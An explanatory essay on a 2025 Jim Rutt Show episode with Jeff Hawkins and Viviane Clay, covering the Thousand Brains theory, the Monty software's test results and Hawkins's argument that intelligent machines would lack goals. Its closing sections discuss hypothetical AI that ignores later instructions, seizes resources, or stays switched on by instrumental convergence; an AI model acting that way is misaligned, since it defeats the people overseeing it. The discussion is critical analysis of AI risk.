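# Jim Rutt's conversation with Jeff Hawkins on the Thousand Brains theory and AI risk

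## The episode, its speakers and the cortical column

*EP 281 Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory* is an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast of long interviews about science, technology and society. The 92-minute episode came out on 4 February 2025. It covers the Thousand Brains theory, an account of how the human brain produces intelligence, which Hawkins set out in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. He and Clay also describe the artificial intelligence their team is building from the theory. Near the end, Hawkins argues that such a machine would have no goals of its own. This claim bears on the debate over the dangers of advanced AI, but it depends on a view of the brain that takes up most of the conversation.

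Hawkins came to neuroscience from the computer industry. He co-founded Palm and Handspring, and designed the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser, and the Treo, one of the first smartphones. He founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and Numenta, the company where he led the research behind the theory, in 2005. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, he set up the non-profit Thousand Brains Project in 2024 to turn the neuroscience into software. Clay directs the project. She has a doctorate in cognitive computing from the University of Osnabrück in Germany, where she worked on sensorimotor learning, which means learning by moving a sensor and linking each sensation to its location. In the episode, Hawkins mostly discusses the theory and Clay the software.

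Rutt had also been a businessman. He ran Network Solutions, which operated the .com, .net and .org domains until its sale in 2000, and then went into scientific research. According to his own biography, he chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, from 2009 to 2012, and later the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. He died on 27 May 2026, aged 72, according to *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026), from the podcast No Way Out.

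Roughly the first fifty minutes of the episode are about neuroscience. The next half hour or so covers the AI project, how it differs from other AI and what it can do so far. Rutt then brings up one last topic, the social implications of AI, and gives Hawkins eight minutes for it. The book follows the same order. Hawkins says the theory fills between a third and a half of *A Thousand Brains*, a second part applies it to AI, and the last part is about intelligence and the future of humanity. Rutt wonders whether a publisher insisted on that last part. Hawkins replies that, on the contrary, people advised him to leave it out as off topic, but he kept it because he might never have such an audience again. Some readers have since told him it is the stupid part of the book, though he thinks it is the best.

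The theory concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. A human neocortex, flattened out, would be about the size of a large dinner napkin and two or three millimetres thick. Hawkins says it makes up about 70% of the brain's volume and treats it as the organ of intelligence, responsible for sight, language, planning and mathematics. He calls the rest the old brain and considers it the source of hunger, fear, aggression and other drives. Many neuroscientists would find this division too sharp. Birds and reptiles have a related structure, the pallium, and the thalamus and cerebellum, which Hawkins counts as old brain, also grew during human evolution and contribute to thought.

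Hawkins and Clay contrast their approach with deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, in which engineers train many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. A large language model is a deep learning system that learns first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks. Rutt asked his guests not to say "AI" when they meant only these systems, since the field is wider. Hawkins instead expects truly intelligent machines to come from the principles of the neocortex. He bases his belief that anyone could copy something so complicated on an idea from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle.

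### One circuit, many copies

In the 1950s Mountcastle recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the cortex, the cells along its path responded to the same stimuli, such as a light touch on the body (Barbas, Zikopoulos and John, 2022, *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*). The responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre across the cortex. Mountcastle called each vertical group of cells a column. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found columns in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, where the cells in a column respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle.

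Different parts of the neocortex do different jobs, yet their circuitry looks remarkably alike. Mountcastle suggested that the human neocortex grew large by repeating one basic element, so that a visual area and a language area run the same procedure on different inputs. Hawkins calls this suggestion brilliant and says we now know it is true. Anatomists can check under a microscope whether the wiring is alike. But it is an inference that similar wiring performs the same computation everywhere, and a further inference that this one computation accounts for nearly everything we call intelligence.

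Hawkins admits that the terminology is a mess, because the literature uses "column" for structures of different sizes. The smallest is the minicolumn, a thread of 100 to 120 cells that runs through the thickness of the cortex and is 30 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Minicolumns form in the womb, as new cells line up along these threads. According to Hawkins, Mountcastle thought the minicolumn was the unit that the cortex repeats, but that it did little by itself. Hawkins uses "column" for a group of several hundred minicolumns. Each column is about a millimetre across, shaped like a small grain of rice standing on end, and has 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. The human neocortex has about 150,000 of these columns.

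These figures roughly agree, since 150,000 columns of 100,000 neurons each would hold 15 billion neurons, a little less than the 18 to 20 billion that Hawkins gives for the whole neocortex. But other estimates put only 50 to 100 minicolumns in a column, which would mean the neocortex has millions of columns. The count depends on where one draws the boundaries between columns, which anatomists have had great trouble finding.

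One column might receive its input from the skin at the tip of an index finger, its neighbour from the next patch of skin, and so on across the hand. If the finger rests on a coffee cup, the column receives only a bit of smooth curve, which could belong to many objects. As the finger slides up to the rim and then round to the handle, the column receives each sensation in turn, and the brain keeps track of where the finger was for each. The theory holds that neurons do this with a kind of coordinate system, called a reference frame. From the sequence, the column can learn the shape of the whole cup, even though its input comes from only one fingertip. A column attached to a patch of the retina is in the same position. Hawkins compares it to a person who looks at the world through a straw and has to move the straw around.

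Hawkins goes well beyond Mountcastle here. On the standard account of vision, the primary visual cortex, or V1, detects small features such as edges and passes them to other areas, which assemble them step by step into objects. Hawkins holds that even a column in V1 can learn complete objects, within limits, and that the connections between areas serve mainly to record how some objects are parts of others. His theory therefore requires both that the columns are alike and that each can model objects well on its own. Evidence that they are alike is not necessarily evidence that each has this ability.

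Rutt had come to the same starting point on his own. Around 2013 he read Mountcastle's *Perceptual Neuroscience* and thought that, if it was right, there might be a master algorithm, and a general learner (a machine able to learn almost any task) might take less work to build than people expected. He told his guests, with some regret, that he did nothing about it. Clay put the idea in engineering terms, saying the team can concentrate on getting one unit right, then copy it many times and attach it to a camera, a touch sensor or an ultrasound probe. Rutt called this a bet, and Hawkins accepted the word but said he felt confident of winning.

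### How alike are the columns?

Rutt's main doubt was how many neuroscientists would agree with Hawkins. He said that, from his reading, most probably agree with Mountcastle to some extent, but not in the strong form that Hawkins and Clay adopt. Hawkins answered that there is a common algorithm, which nature tweaks. His example was V1, which has extra layers in monkeys and humans that dogs, cats and rats lack. All these animals can see, so the extra layers cannot be essential for seeing. He said that a scientist who looks for differences will find them, but that it makes sense to work out what the regions share first and come back to the tweaks later.

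As a research strategy this is hard to fault. Whether it meets Rutt's doubt depends on how large the tweaks are.

Both men cited blindness as evidence in the episode. In blind people, regions that normally process vision respond to sound and touch. A review of August 2026, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, describes how orderly this can be. Area MT, which responds to moving images in sighted people, responds in blind people to movement that they hear or feel. Upper visual areas that normally process the location of objects help to locate sounds. This supports Mountcastle's case because it means that the circuits of the visual cortex are not tied to the eyes. But it also raises a difficulty, because if MT deals with motion whichever sense supplies it, then MT has a speciality that interchangeable columns would not obviously have. Hawkins could reply that the speciality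 comes from MT's long-distance connections and not from its internal circuit, but the mechanism is still in dispute.

A second problem with the blindness evidence is that a brain region may respond to something without being useful for it. Many blind people read Braille at about 7.5 characters a second, feeling differences of a couple of millimetres in the layout of the dots, according to *Against cortical reorganisation*, a sceptical 2023 review. Years of practice might sharpen touch without any help from visual cortex that has switched to processing touch. Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex during Braille reading, but *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations* (2024) points out that activity alone cannot tell us what information a region carries.

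Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, tested this directly in one patient with very poor sight who could read both greatly magnified print and Braille. Parts of the patient's visual cortex responded when the patient touched Braille. The researchers then applied repeated magnetic pulses to the brain to test whether these parts contributed to the task, and concluded that they played no causal role in telling the characters apart. The result comes from a single patient with some remaining vision, so it may not carry over to people blind from birth.

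Research on people born blind gives mixed evidence about how flexible the cortex is. Readers have to learn that a letter and its mirror image are different, as with b and d. In sighted readers, a patch of cortex called the visual word form area helps with this. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (2026) reports that in blind readers other regions do it, some in visual cortex and some outside, while the word form area keeps only part of its usual role in reading. The cortex is flexible, but the pattern is messier than one would expect if any column could take over any job.

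The anatomical evidence once seemed to support Hawkins strongly. Early counts found the same number of neurons, 80 to 120, in cylinders 0.03 millimetres wide across several areas and species. The main exception was primate V1, with about 270, which Hawkins mentioned. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* (2022) recounts this history but adds that more recent work has not supported a uniform sheet or a standard minicolumn. Opinion is still divided. In 2024, *Laying the foundations for a theory of consciousness* described the minicolumn as the basic functional unit of the cortex, with a uniform layout across species. Another 2024 review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, collects examples of modules from a wide range of mammals, including the "barrels" in rodent cortex, which each serve one whisker.

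Barbas and colleagues describe differences between cortical areas that are harder to reconcile with the idea of tweaks. On their account, the layers of the cortex change gradually and systematically from one area to the next. The layers are most sharply marked in V1 and become less distinct further forward along the visual pathway. Parts of the temporal pole, at the front end, have no layer 4. Clay told Rutt that layer 4 is the usual input layer of a column. An area without one must receive its signals some other way, which is a bigger change than adding machinery to a common plan. Hawkins could answer with evidence from the same paper. In rodents only the whisker area has a well-developed layer 4, and rats can still see, so perhaps the algorithm can tolerate a good deal of variation in the layers, though nobody can say how much until the algorithm is known.

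The idea of the column as a unit faces stronger objections than the general idea of a repeated circuit. Haueis and Margulies (2026) argue in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* that the term "cortical column" has persistently failed in its main purpose, to name a building block that performs the same computation across areas and species. One reason is that stained sections show vertical bands of cells but no boundaries between columns. Minicolumns are not clearly separate units either, since in cat visual cortex some 90% of synapses connect with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre away from the minicolumn, though connections of that length could still stay inside one of Hawkins's larger columns. Many areas also do not respond in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, the maps of different sound features often occupy particular layers instead of extending through the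 full depth of the cortex.

Some animals also lack columns without apparent harm. Rats and squirrels have cells that prefer lines at a particular angle, but those cells do not form columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns, the bands in V1 that favour one eye or the other, and some others had them in only part of V1, although their vision was intact. Hawkins argues that V1's extra layers cannot be essential because dogs see without them. By the same reasoning, these columns cannot be essential either. He could fairly object that an ocular dominance band differs from his column, which he defines by the patch of skin or retina that sends it input.

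Haueis and Margulies propose that researchers stop treating the column as the building block of the cortex, though they do not deny that columns exist. Researchers could either give up the search for a building block or replace the column with the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with no fixed boundary in space. Whether all mammals share this pattern is an open question. *Short excitatory projections promote burst activity and modular functional organization*, a paper of November 2026, explores whether column-like behaviour could arise simply because neurons connect mostly to others nearby.

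A microcircuit of this kind would preserve most of what Mountcastle proposed. It would be more of a problem for Hawkins, whose theory says each column holds its own model of the cup and so requires some way to tell where one column ends and the next begins. Clay's software avoids this problem because a programmer decides where each unit ends.

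## Reference frames, voting and the machines built on them

According to the theory, a column learns the coffee cup from one fingertip in steps. When the finger touches the rim, the column receives one feature, a thin curved edge, and links it to its estimate of where the finger is on the cup. As the finger slides down the side, the column receives signals about the movement and adds the movement to the old location to get the new one, as a ship's navigator works out a position from speed and heading. Neuroscientists call this path integration. The column then links the smooth wall to the new location. After a few more touches, it holds a set of feature-and-location pairs that together describe the cup.

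On later touches the links also work in reverse. As the finger moves towards the handle, the updated location activates the feature that the column stored there, so the column predicts the handle before the finger reaches it. Hawkins bases his argument for reference frames on such predictions. Someone who picks up a familiar cup notices a new chip in the rim straight away, so the brain must have expected a smooth one. To form that expectation for a particular patch of skin, it had to track where the patch was on the cup. This is a good argument that the brain as a whole tracks the location, but a weaker one that every column does so itself, since one area could work out the location and send it to the others.

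Numenta published the model in stages. In a 2017 paper in *Frontiers in Neural Circuits*, Hawkins, Subutai Ahmad and Yuwei Cui described columns that learn objects from features and locations. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function* and *Locations in the Neocortex*, both from 2019, proposed how neurons could represent the location. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay summarise the model by layer. Features arrive in layer 4, and layer 6 represents the location. Activity in both layers changes with every movement, while layer 3 carries a steady signal for the whole object.

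A single finger needs several touches to recognise the cup, but a hand can do it in one grasp. Suppose one finger feels a rim, which could belong to a cup, bowl or jar. Another feels a straight wall, which fits a cup, jar or soup can, and a third feels a handle, which fits a cup, jug or saucepan. Only the cup fits all three. In the theory, long-range connections carry each column's candidates to the others, and candidates that don't fit the shared evidence drop out. Hawkins calls this voting, though it is closer to comparing lists than to majority rule.

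Hawkins also uses voting to answer an old objection. Vision researchers used to tell him that vision cannot depend on movement, because people can recognise a picture that appears too briefly for the eyes to move. He now replies that people needed movement to learn the object. When the picture flashes up, many columns each receive a piece of it, and they vote to identify the object.

### The search for grid cells in the cortex

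Neurons need some kind of coordinate system to represent a location, and biologists already knew of one. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat's hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Each place cell fires when the animal is in one spot. Grid cells, which Hafting and colleagues reported in 2005 in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Hawkins used his dining room to explain the difference to Rutt. If he moves the furniture, many place cells change their responses, but the grid cells keep theirs, because they supply the background coordinates, not the room's contents.

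These cells track where the body is in a room. Hawkins guessed that the neocortex uses similar ones to track where a sensor is on an object, because the mechanism is so complicated that it more likely evolved once and was copied than evolved twice. He told Rutt that researchers have since found equivalents everywhere they have looked in the cortex.

Hawkins is more cautious in his own paper, which he and his co-authors revised in August 2026. They write that there is still no conclusive evidence that all columns have reference frames for objects, or that grid cells in layer 6 provide those frames, but they cite a good deal of indirect evidence. Several teams have found grid-like activity in the neocortex, some with brain scans and some with electrodes. In mice, signals about movement reach layer 6 even in V1, as the theory requires.

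Much of this evidence concerns a different kind of location, though. Long and Zhang (2021) found grid cells in the touch area of the rat's cortex, but those cells tracked the rat's position in its enclosure, not the position of a paw or whisker on an object. Brain scans also cannot show what a single column does, because each measurement averages over a great many neurons. The closest match so far comes from Yu and colleagues (2025), who found grid-like responses in the human parietal cortex to the positions of coloured circles within a larger object, but nobody knows which layer produced these responses.

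A decisive experiment would be hard to carry out. Researchers would have to record from many cells deep in the cortex while an awake animal explored a familiar object. Identifying grid cells usually takes minutes of recording, and their activity does not form a neat grid in three dimensions. Hawkins and colleagues also say that failing to find grid cells would not disprove the main conjectures, since the cortex might build reference frames in some other way. A positive result would therefore be more informative than a negative one. A better test is whether activity in a single column depends on where its sensor is on a familiar object, whatever kind of cell is responsible.

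### From coffee cups to democracy

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt could accept that evolution had copied place and grid cells into the cortex. But Hawkins also holds that the brain stores all knowledge in reference frames, including knowledge of things that have no shape, and Rutt said he found this hard to grasp. He asked how a geometric code could handle the syntax of a language, or the way a deer browses. Hawkins added democracy and mathematics as harder examples, and admitted that he and his colleagues have only parts of the answer.

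History was his easiest example, since people already arrange events by place or on a timeline. He suggested that in mathematics, concepts could be locations and operations could be movements between them, so a mathematician who applies a familiar transformation can predict where it will lead. Clay said that syntax depends largely on where words go relative to one another, which is what a reference frame records. Meaning would come from long-range connections between a word and the models of sights and sounds the brain has already learned.

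These examples only illustrate how the idea might work. Hawkins believes it because the cortex is uniform, so anyone who doubts that similar wiring means the same computation has little reason to accept this step.

Some independent evidence supports Hawkins's view. In *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Gridlike Code* (2016), Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens scanned the brains of volunteers who were thinking about a cartoon bird whose neck and legs changed length. The signal varied as it would if grid cells were tracking movement through a two-dimensional space of bird shapes. Later studies report similar signals when people compare others' social standing. But the experimenters in the bird study chose material with two measurable dimensions, which most concepts lack.

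A programmer's blog post, *Thoughts on Hawkins’ “A Thousand Brains”*, presses this point. If thinking is a kind of movement, the programmer argues, it should take longer to judge a long chess move than a short one. Hawkins can avoid that prediction because he allows reference frames with any number of dimensions, and extra dimensions open up short cuts. But in such a space almost any idea can lie next to almost any other, so the claim that thinking is movement rules out very little. The programmer also asks whether word embeddings would count as reference frames. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words as points in a space of many dimensions. If they do count, deep learning already has some of what Hawkins says it lacks.

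Rutt also brought up the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a cell that seems to respond only to one celebrity. Hawkins called this a bit of a myth. In a layer of 5,000 cells, perhaps 2% are active at a time, and those 100 cells together represent the person. Each of them also helps represent other things, even if the researchers never showed a picture of those things.

### How Monty works

Monty is the software that Clay's team built to try the theory out. It is named after Mountcastle, and the team released the code in November 2024 for anyone to use. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) presents it as a first step towards a platform for AI and robotics.

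A sensor module takes raw data from one small patch, such as a 64-by-64-pixel close-up from a camera that also measures depth. It converts the data into a short message that gives the surface's location and orientation, along with features such as colour and curvature. Every part of Monty uses this message format, so a learning module can take input from a camera, a touch sensor or another learning module without any change to its code. The learning module, which models a column, stores each message as a point in an object's reference frame.

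To recognise an object, the learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one names an object, an orientation and a location on the object, and has a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves by *v*, the module updates the location *x* in every hypothesis:

*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *R*⁻¹*v*

Here *R* is the orientation that the hypothesis assigns to the object, and *R*⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. If a mug is lying on its side, an upward movement of the sensor runs across the mug, not towards its rim. The module then compares what it senses with what it has stored near the new location. A match raises the hypothesis's score and a surface at the wrong angle lowers it, but a wrong colour never does, so shape counts for more than appearance. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin or the steps run out.

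Votes between learning modules include position as well as the name of an object. If one module's best guess is that its sensor is on the rim of a mug, and a second module's sensor is five centimetres below the first, the vote specifies where on the mug the second sensor should be. Two modules' votes for "mug" do not reinforce each other if they place the mug in different positions.

In February 2025 Clay said that Monty needed to see an object from 14 angles, or feel its way around it once, to recognise it from new viewpoints. It could do little beyond sensing, and could not manipulate things or represent how they behave, such as how a stapler opens. Rutt suggested learning Atari video games as a demonstration, but that would have to wait because the games have moving balls. Clay instead proposed software that guides an untrained person in moving an ultrasound probe.

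### What the tests found

Later that year, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) reported the first measurements of Monty in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. They tested it on 77 household objects in a simulator. During training, they showed it each object from 14 angles, matching the six faces and eight corners of a cube, and gave it the object's identity and orientation. Random guessing would identify the object correctly 1.3% of the time.

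| Test condition | Objects identified | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar orientations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most impressive because Monty had never encountered noise, those orientations or a blue banana, yet it still identified nearly three in four objects. The conditions were easy in other ways, since each object appeared alone and motionless, and the simulator supplied exact depth measurements before the researchers added noise.

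Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. For example, when its two best guesses are a mug and a soup can, it moves the sensor to where the mug's handle should be. This was a small improvement over following the curves of the surface, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Adding learning modules that vote cut the number of steps much more, while accuracy stayed about level. Some of this gain may not come from voting, because Monty stopped as soon as any two modules were confident, and with more modules, two are more likely to finish early anyway.

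To compare Monty with deep learning, the researchers used vision transformers, a standard type of neural network for images. One network, trained from scratch on the same 14 views of each object as Monty, did much worse. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them and the network about 30%. A second network, already trained on 14 million other images, matched Monty at naming objects but was poor at judging their orientation. When trained on the objects one at a time, this network forgot the earlier ones, while Monty forgot little.

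The team estimates that Monty's training took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the second network's. But most of the network's computation went into earlier training on more than 21,000 categories of image, so it had learned far more than 77 household objects. To recognize an object, Monty has to search through every object it knows, so the work grows in proportion to the number it has learned. Leadholm and colleagues say their main aim was to show what Monty can do, not to prove it better than all other systems.

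The paper on "heterarchy" that Hawkins mentioned in the episode also appeared in July 2025, and he revised it in 2026. It contains theory and no performance tests. In a heterarchy, areas of the cortex work partly in a hierarchy and partly side by side. The paper's main example is a cup with a logo on it. A column in a higher area models the cup while one in a lower area models the logo, and the connections between them record which point on the logo lies at which point on the cup. Because the brain learns this point by point, it can handle a logo that bends in the middle. The theory predicts that neighbouring areas represent the whole and the part at the same time, which experimenters could check.

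The paper also proposes a new role for the thalamus: rotating incoming signals so that a tilted cup still matches the stored model. Hawkins counts the thalamus as part of the old brain. If he is right about its role, the neocortex partly relies on the old brain to recognise things, and the two are less separate than he suggested to Rutt.

Monty has developed since the episode. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists work on objects made of parts, ultrasound, object behaviours and planning actions. In the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for the following year: a larger community, a developer platform and more capabilities. Behaviour remains the hardest gap because the theory was about fixed structure, and the project's *Object Behaviors* describes how to extend it to things that change over time. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor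 Object Inference* (2026) identifies a related weakness. Monty gathers the same evidence whether it meets a smooth patch, a curve and then an edge, or the same three in reverse. This hardly matters for a cup, but an opening stapler differs from a closing one only in the order of events.

### The case against deep learning

Clay objects to deep learning mainly because standard training assumes independent examples, which engineers can shuffle and show to a network many times. A robot cannot shuffle its experience, because each movement determines what it senses next. Hawkins added that deep learning needs enormous amounts of data, while a person can learn to use a new tool in a few tries without forgetting how to use the old ones. He thinks deep learning works well where there is plenty of data and a known right answer, but he sees no way except methods like his to make robots that can build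 a habitat on Mars and improvise their own tools.

Rutt offered a thought experiment about a 17-year-old with an IQ of 90 who has spent years in the back seat of a car, paying little attention to the road. After two weeks of practice, this teenager can drive without being a menace, and after a thousand hours drives reasonably well. Rutt challenges enthusiasts for large language models to get the same result from the same data, and says this silences them every time. Clay agreed and said she saw no way for deep neural networks to solve a task like driving.

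Rutt's challenge is about how much data a system needs, while Clay's remark is about what it can ever do. Her claim was already doubtful when she made it, because Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on deep learning, were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. The networks are an essential part of Waymo's driving system, though they did not learn to drive unaided, since its engineers also give the cars detailed maps and laser sensors.

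Deep learning's success in mathematics is even harder to reconcile with Hawkins's view, because he had offered mathematics as an example of knowledge that depends on reference frames. Systems built without explicit reference frames have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Hawkins could reply that the networks must have formed something similar during training, but then engineers would not need to design it in.

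The guests' criticism is stronger for vision. Leadholm and colleagues cite earlier studies in which image classifiers, trained on far more data than Monty, recognised objects more by texture than by shape, whereas people rely mainly on shape. A system that had learned how things are built would be expected to rely more on shape. But the classifiers' reliance on texture is a bias, not an inability, since the pretrained network named the household objects as well as Monty did.

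Rutt's example holds up better on the amount of data. A thousand hours at 30 miles an hour is 30,000 miles, whereas Waymo has used millions of miles on real roads and billions in simulation. His comparison is not quite fair, because it leaves out the 17 years the teenager has spent learning to judge distances, avoid collisions and guess what other people will do. An AI system's general training plays a similar part. After that training, a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though it keeps nothing from them once the conversation ends unless someone stores it. Even if general training is counted on both sides, AI systems still use more data, at least for language. Leadholm and colleagues note that today's models train on orders of magnitude more text than any child hears or reads.

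Monty's results suggest that built-in structure can close some of this gap. It learned 77 objects from about a thousand views, and the only network that named them as accurately had needed 14 million extra images. Driving would be a much harder test because almost everything that matters on a road moves, and Monty's published scores are all for stationary objects.

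## Hawkins's argument that intelligence has no goals of its own

Monty so far does little more than recognise objects, but Hawkins expects later machines built on the same principles to be fast, strong and able to act on the world. Near the end of the episode he told Rutt that this does not frighten him. Many people assume that a machine with a copy of the neocortex would soon start wanting things, as a person does, and Hawkins thinks they have mistaken what the neocortex does. The episode has room only for an outline, but Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains*, gives the full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

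1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. A model, like a map, has no goals or values.
3. Human drives such as hunger, fear and aggression come from the old brain.
4. Engineers can copy the neocortex and leave those drives out.
5. An intelligent machine will therefore have only the goals that people give it.
6. The danger therefore lies in how people use such machines.

Hawkins's argument depends largely on how intelligence is defined. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book, he compared the brain's model to an architect's model of a house, which shows how the house will look from any side and how far the garage is from the pool. The brain's model also includes how things behave, so a person can try out an action in imagination before taking it. Many AI researchers define intelligence differently, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range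 of situations. This definition doesn't specify which goals an intelligent system has, but it requires the system to have some.

Hawkins writes that a general can use a map to surround and destroy an army, while a trader can use the same map to exchange goods in peace. He thinks the same is true of the brain's model of the world. A person with an aggressive old brain and a person with a kind one may have much the same model and use it for different purposes.

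The book illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies, without any feeling, that it knows two places where there used to be food. One route follows a river, and the other crosses a field where tigers live. At the word "tiger", the old brain sets the heart racing and releases chemicals into the neocortex that in effect order it to drop the idea. The hunger and the fear both come from the old brain, but only the neocortex knows the routes. The animal presumably then heads for the river, an aim that neither part had at the start.

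Hawkins does not always keep to this division. Elsewhere in the book he describes the neocortex as wanting to refuse a slice of cake and says the old brain usually wins. That conflicts with his claim that the neocortex wants nothing. He could answer that the wish to stay healthy also comes from the old brain, and that the neocortex only works out what cake will do in the long run. That would make the theory consistent, but the struggle would then be between two old-brain motives, one of which works through the neocortex's model and can lead a person to act against appetite.

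The comparison with a map is also weaker for a machine that has to learn. Unlike a map, which people draw, a column learns by moving its sensor, so something has to decide where the sensor goes next. Monty already makes this choice when it moves to the place where a mug's handle should be. Its programmers wrote the rule, which fits Hawkins's claim that goals come from people. But a learning machine of this kind still has at least one aim, to find out more, before anyone gives it a job.

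### Old brain and new brain

Neuroscientists object most to the premise about the old brain. Hawkins writes that the brain evolved by adding new parts on top of older ones, and that the neocortex is the newest. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, call this kind of account a widespread misconception. Introductory psychology textbooks still teach it, but neurobiologists rejected it long ago, along with the idea that the newer layers brought the more complex abilities. The phrase "lizard brain", which Rutt used in the episode, reflects the same account. Salon covered the paper in *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020), under a headline that calls the model all wrong.

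The best-known version is Paul MacLean's "triune brain", with a reptilian part, an early mammalian part and a late mammalian part. MacLean compared them to three connected computers, each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) quotes this passage and calls the theory outdated. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) explains that the theory is mistaken because reptiles already have counterparts of the structures it reserves for mammals, although their size and proportion differ. Hawkins's version is milder, since he has two parts instead of three and compares them to roommates who must cooperate to get anything done. MacLean also grouped the thalamus with the neocortex, which Hawkins does not.

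The critics are right about evolution, but Hawkins's argument about machines requires only that the circuits that learn about the world be separate from the circuits that supply motives, whether or not the neocortex is new. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI and credits Hawkins with getting him interested in the subject, has proposed a similar division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts out useless and becomes more helpful to the animal as it learns. It includes the neocortex and its counterparts in other animals, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. Simple forms of it go back to the earliest vertebrates. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, pushes the learning subsystem towards plans that win allies, for example, and away from plans that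 lead to falling off a cliff.

This version keeps the distinction Hawkins's argument needs but draws the boundary in a different place. Hawkins told Rutt that his team is not copying the amygdala, for example, because of its role in aggression and the fight-or-flight response. Byrnes puts the amygdala on the learning side, so an engineer who copied everything on that side would also copy some of the machinery of emotion. Byrnes agrees that goals are separate from intelligence, but he rejects Hawkins's conclusion and considers brain-like AI a serious danger.

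Hawkins has a good reason to think that nobody will build human emotions by accident. On his theory, fear should be much harder to copy than intelligence, because the old brain consists of many organs with different designs, while intelligence needs only one repeated circuit. But he would keep some of the old brain's functions. According to the book, a useful machine also needs basic movements, built-in safety rules and some form of motivation. Without motivation, the robots he hopes to send to Mars might spend all day in the sun charging their batteries.

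### From a harmless map to a harmless machine

Hawkins told Rutt that the model has to sit inside something else, that someone has to assign it tasks, and that people must be careful about that part. Yet he also said that his team's work carries no risk in itself, and he dismissed as nonsense the idea that such machines might get out of control. The model's lack of goals doesn't show that a whole machine containing it would stay under control. In his own example, the map becomes dangerous once the general picks it up, and a working robot contains both a model like the map and something that does the general's job.

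The book argues separately for the safety of the whole machine. One argument concerns goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues a goal that harms people and they cannot stop it. The usual example is a machine told to make paper clips that turns all the Earth's resources into them. Hawkins says this would require two unlikely things. The machine would have to obey its first instruction and ignore all later ones, which he finds as improbable as a self-driving car that accepts a destination and then refuses to stop. It would also have to seize enough of the world's resources to defeat every human effort against it. He argues that societies do not let one person launch nuclear missiles or control the whole internet, and that they should be equally careful with machines.

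These points are reasonable, but they are about good engineering and cautious institutions, and the neuroscience adds nothing to them. The car comparison also assumes that a machine would resist new instructions only if somebody designed it to. Critics reject this assumption, citing instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with very different final goals would have the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

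Hawkins also rejects the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines until people can no longer follow what the machines are doing. Silicon can run almost a million times faster than neurons, but a robot cannot drill a hole a million times faster, and a neuroscientist made of silicon would still have to wait while someone trained the rats. Knowledge has to come from the world, so faster computation alone cannot increase it. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a machine could work on some problems at full speed. Designing AI systems is also mostly work on computers, though the experiments take time.

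The book itself provides another reason why the limit is weaker than it looks. Engineers could spend years training one construction robot and then copy what it has learned into a dozen others by the next day. Hawkins's argument is a good one against the idea that a machine could come to know everything overnight, but a machine could do great harm while knowing much less.

Some people fear that humanity is in the same position as indigenous peoples who felt secure until invaders arrived with better weapons. Hawkins answers that greed and the desire for dominance, both old-brain drives, caused the destruction, and that technology only helped. He adds that diseases, which involved no intelligence, killed the most people. From this he concludes that anything able to copy itself is more dangerous than anything merely intelligent. But the example of disease also counts against the idea that danger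 requires human-like drives, because a virus has no greed or desire to dominate.

### Rutt on consciousness and will

Rutt accepted the argument and said that people who fear machines will develop desires confuse intelligence with consciousness. He said that some conscious people are not very bright and some intelligent systems are probably not conscious. He saw no reason to expect volition, or anything like consciousness, to appear in a machine unless somebody engineers it in.

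That conflates several things that can exist separately. A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to achieve, whether or not it feels anything. A drive is a standing motive that nobody assigned, such as hunger. Volition here means the ability to choose one's own goals, and consciousness means having experiences.

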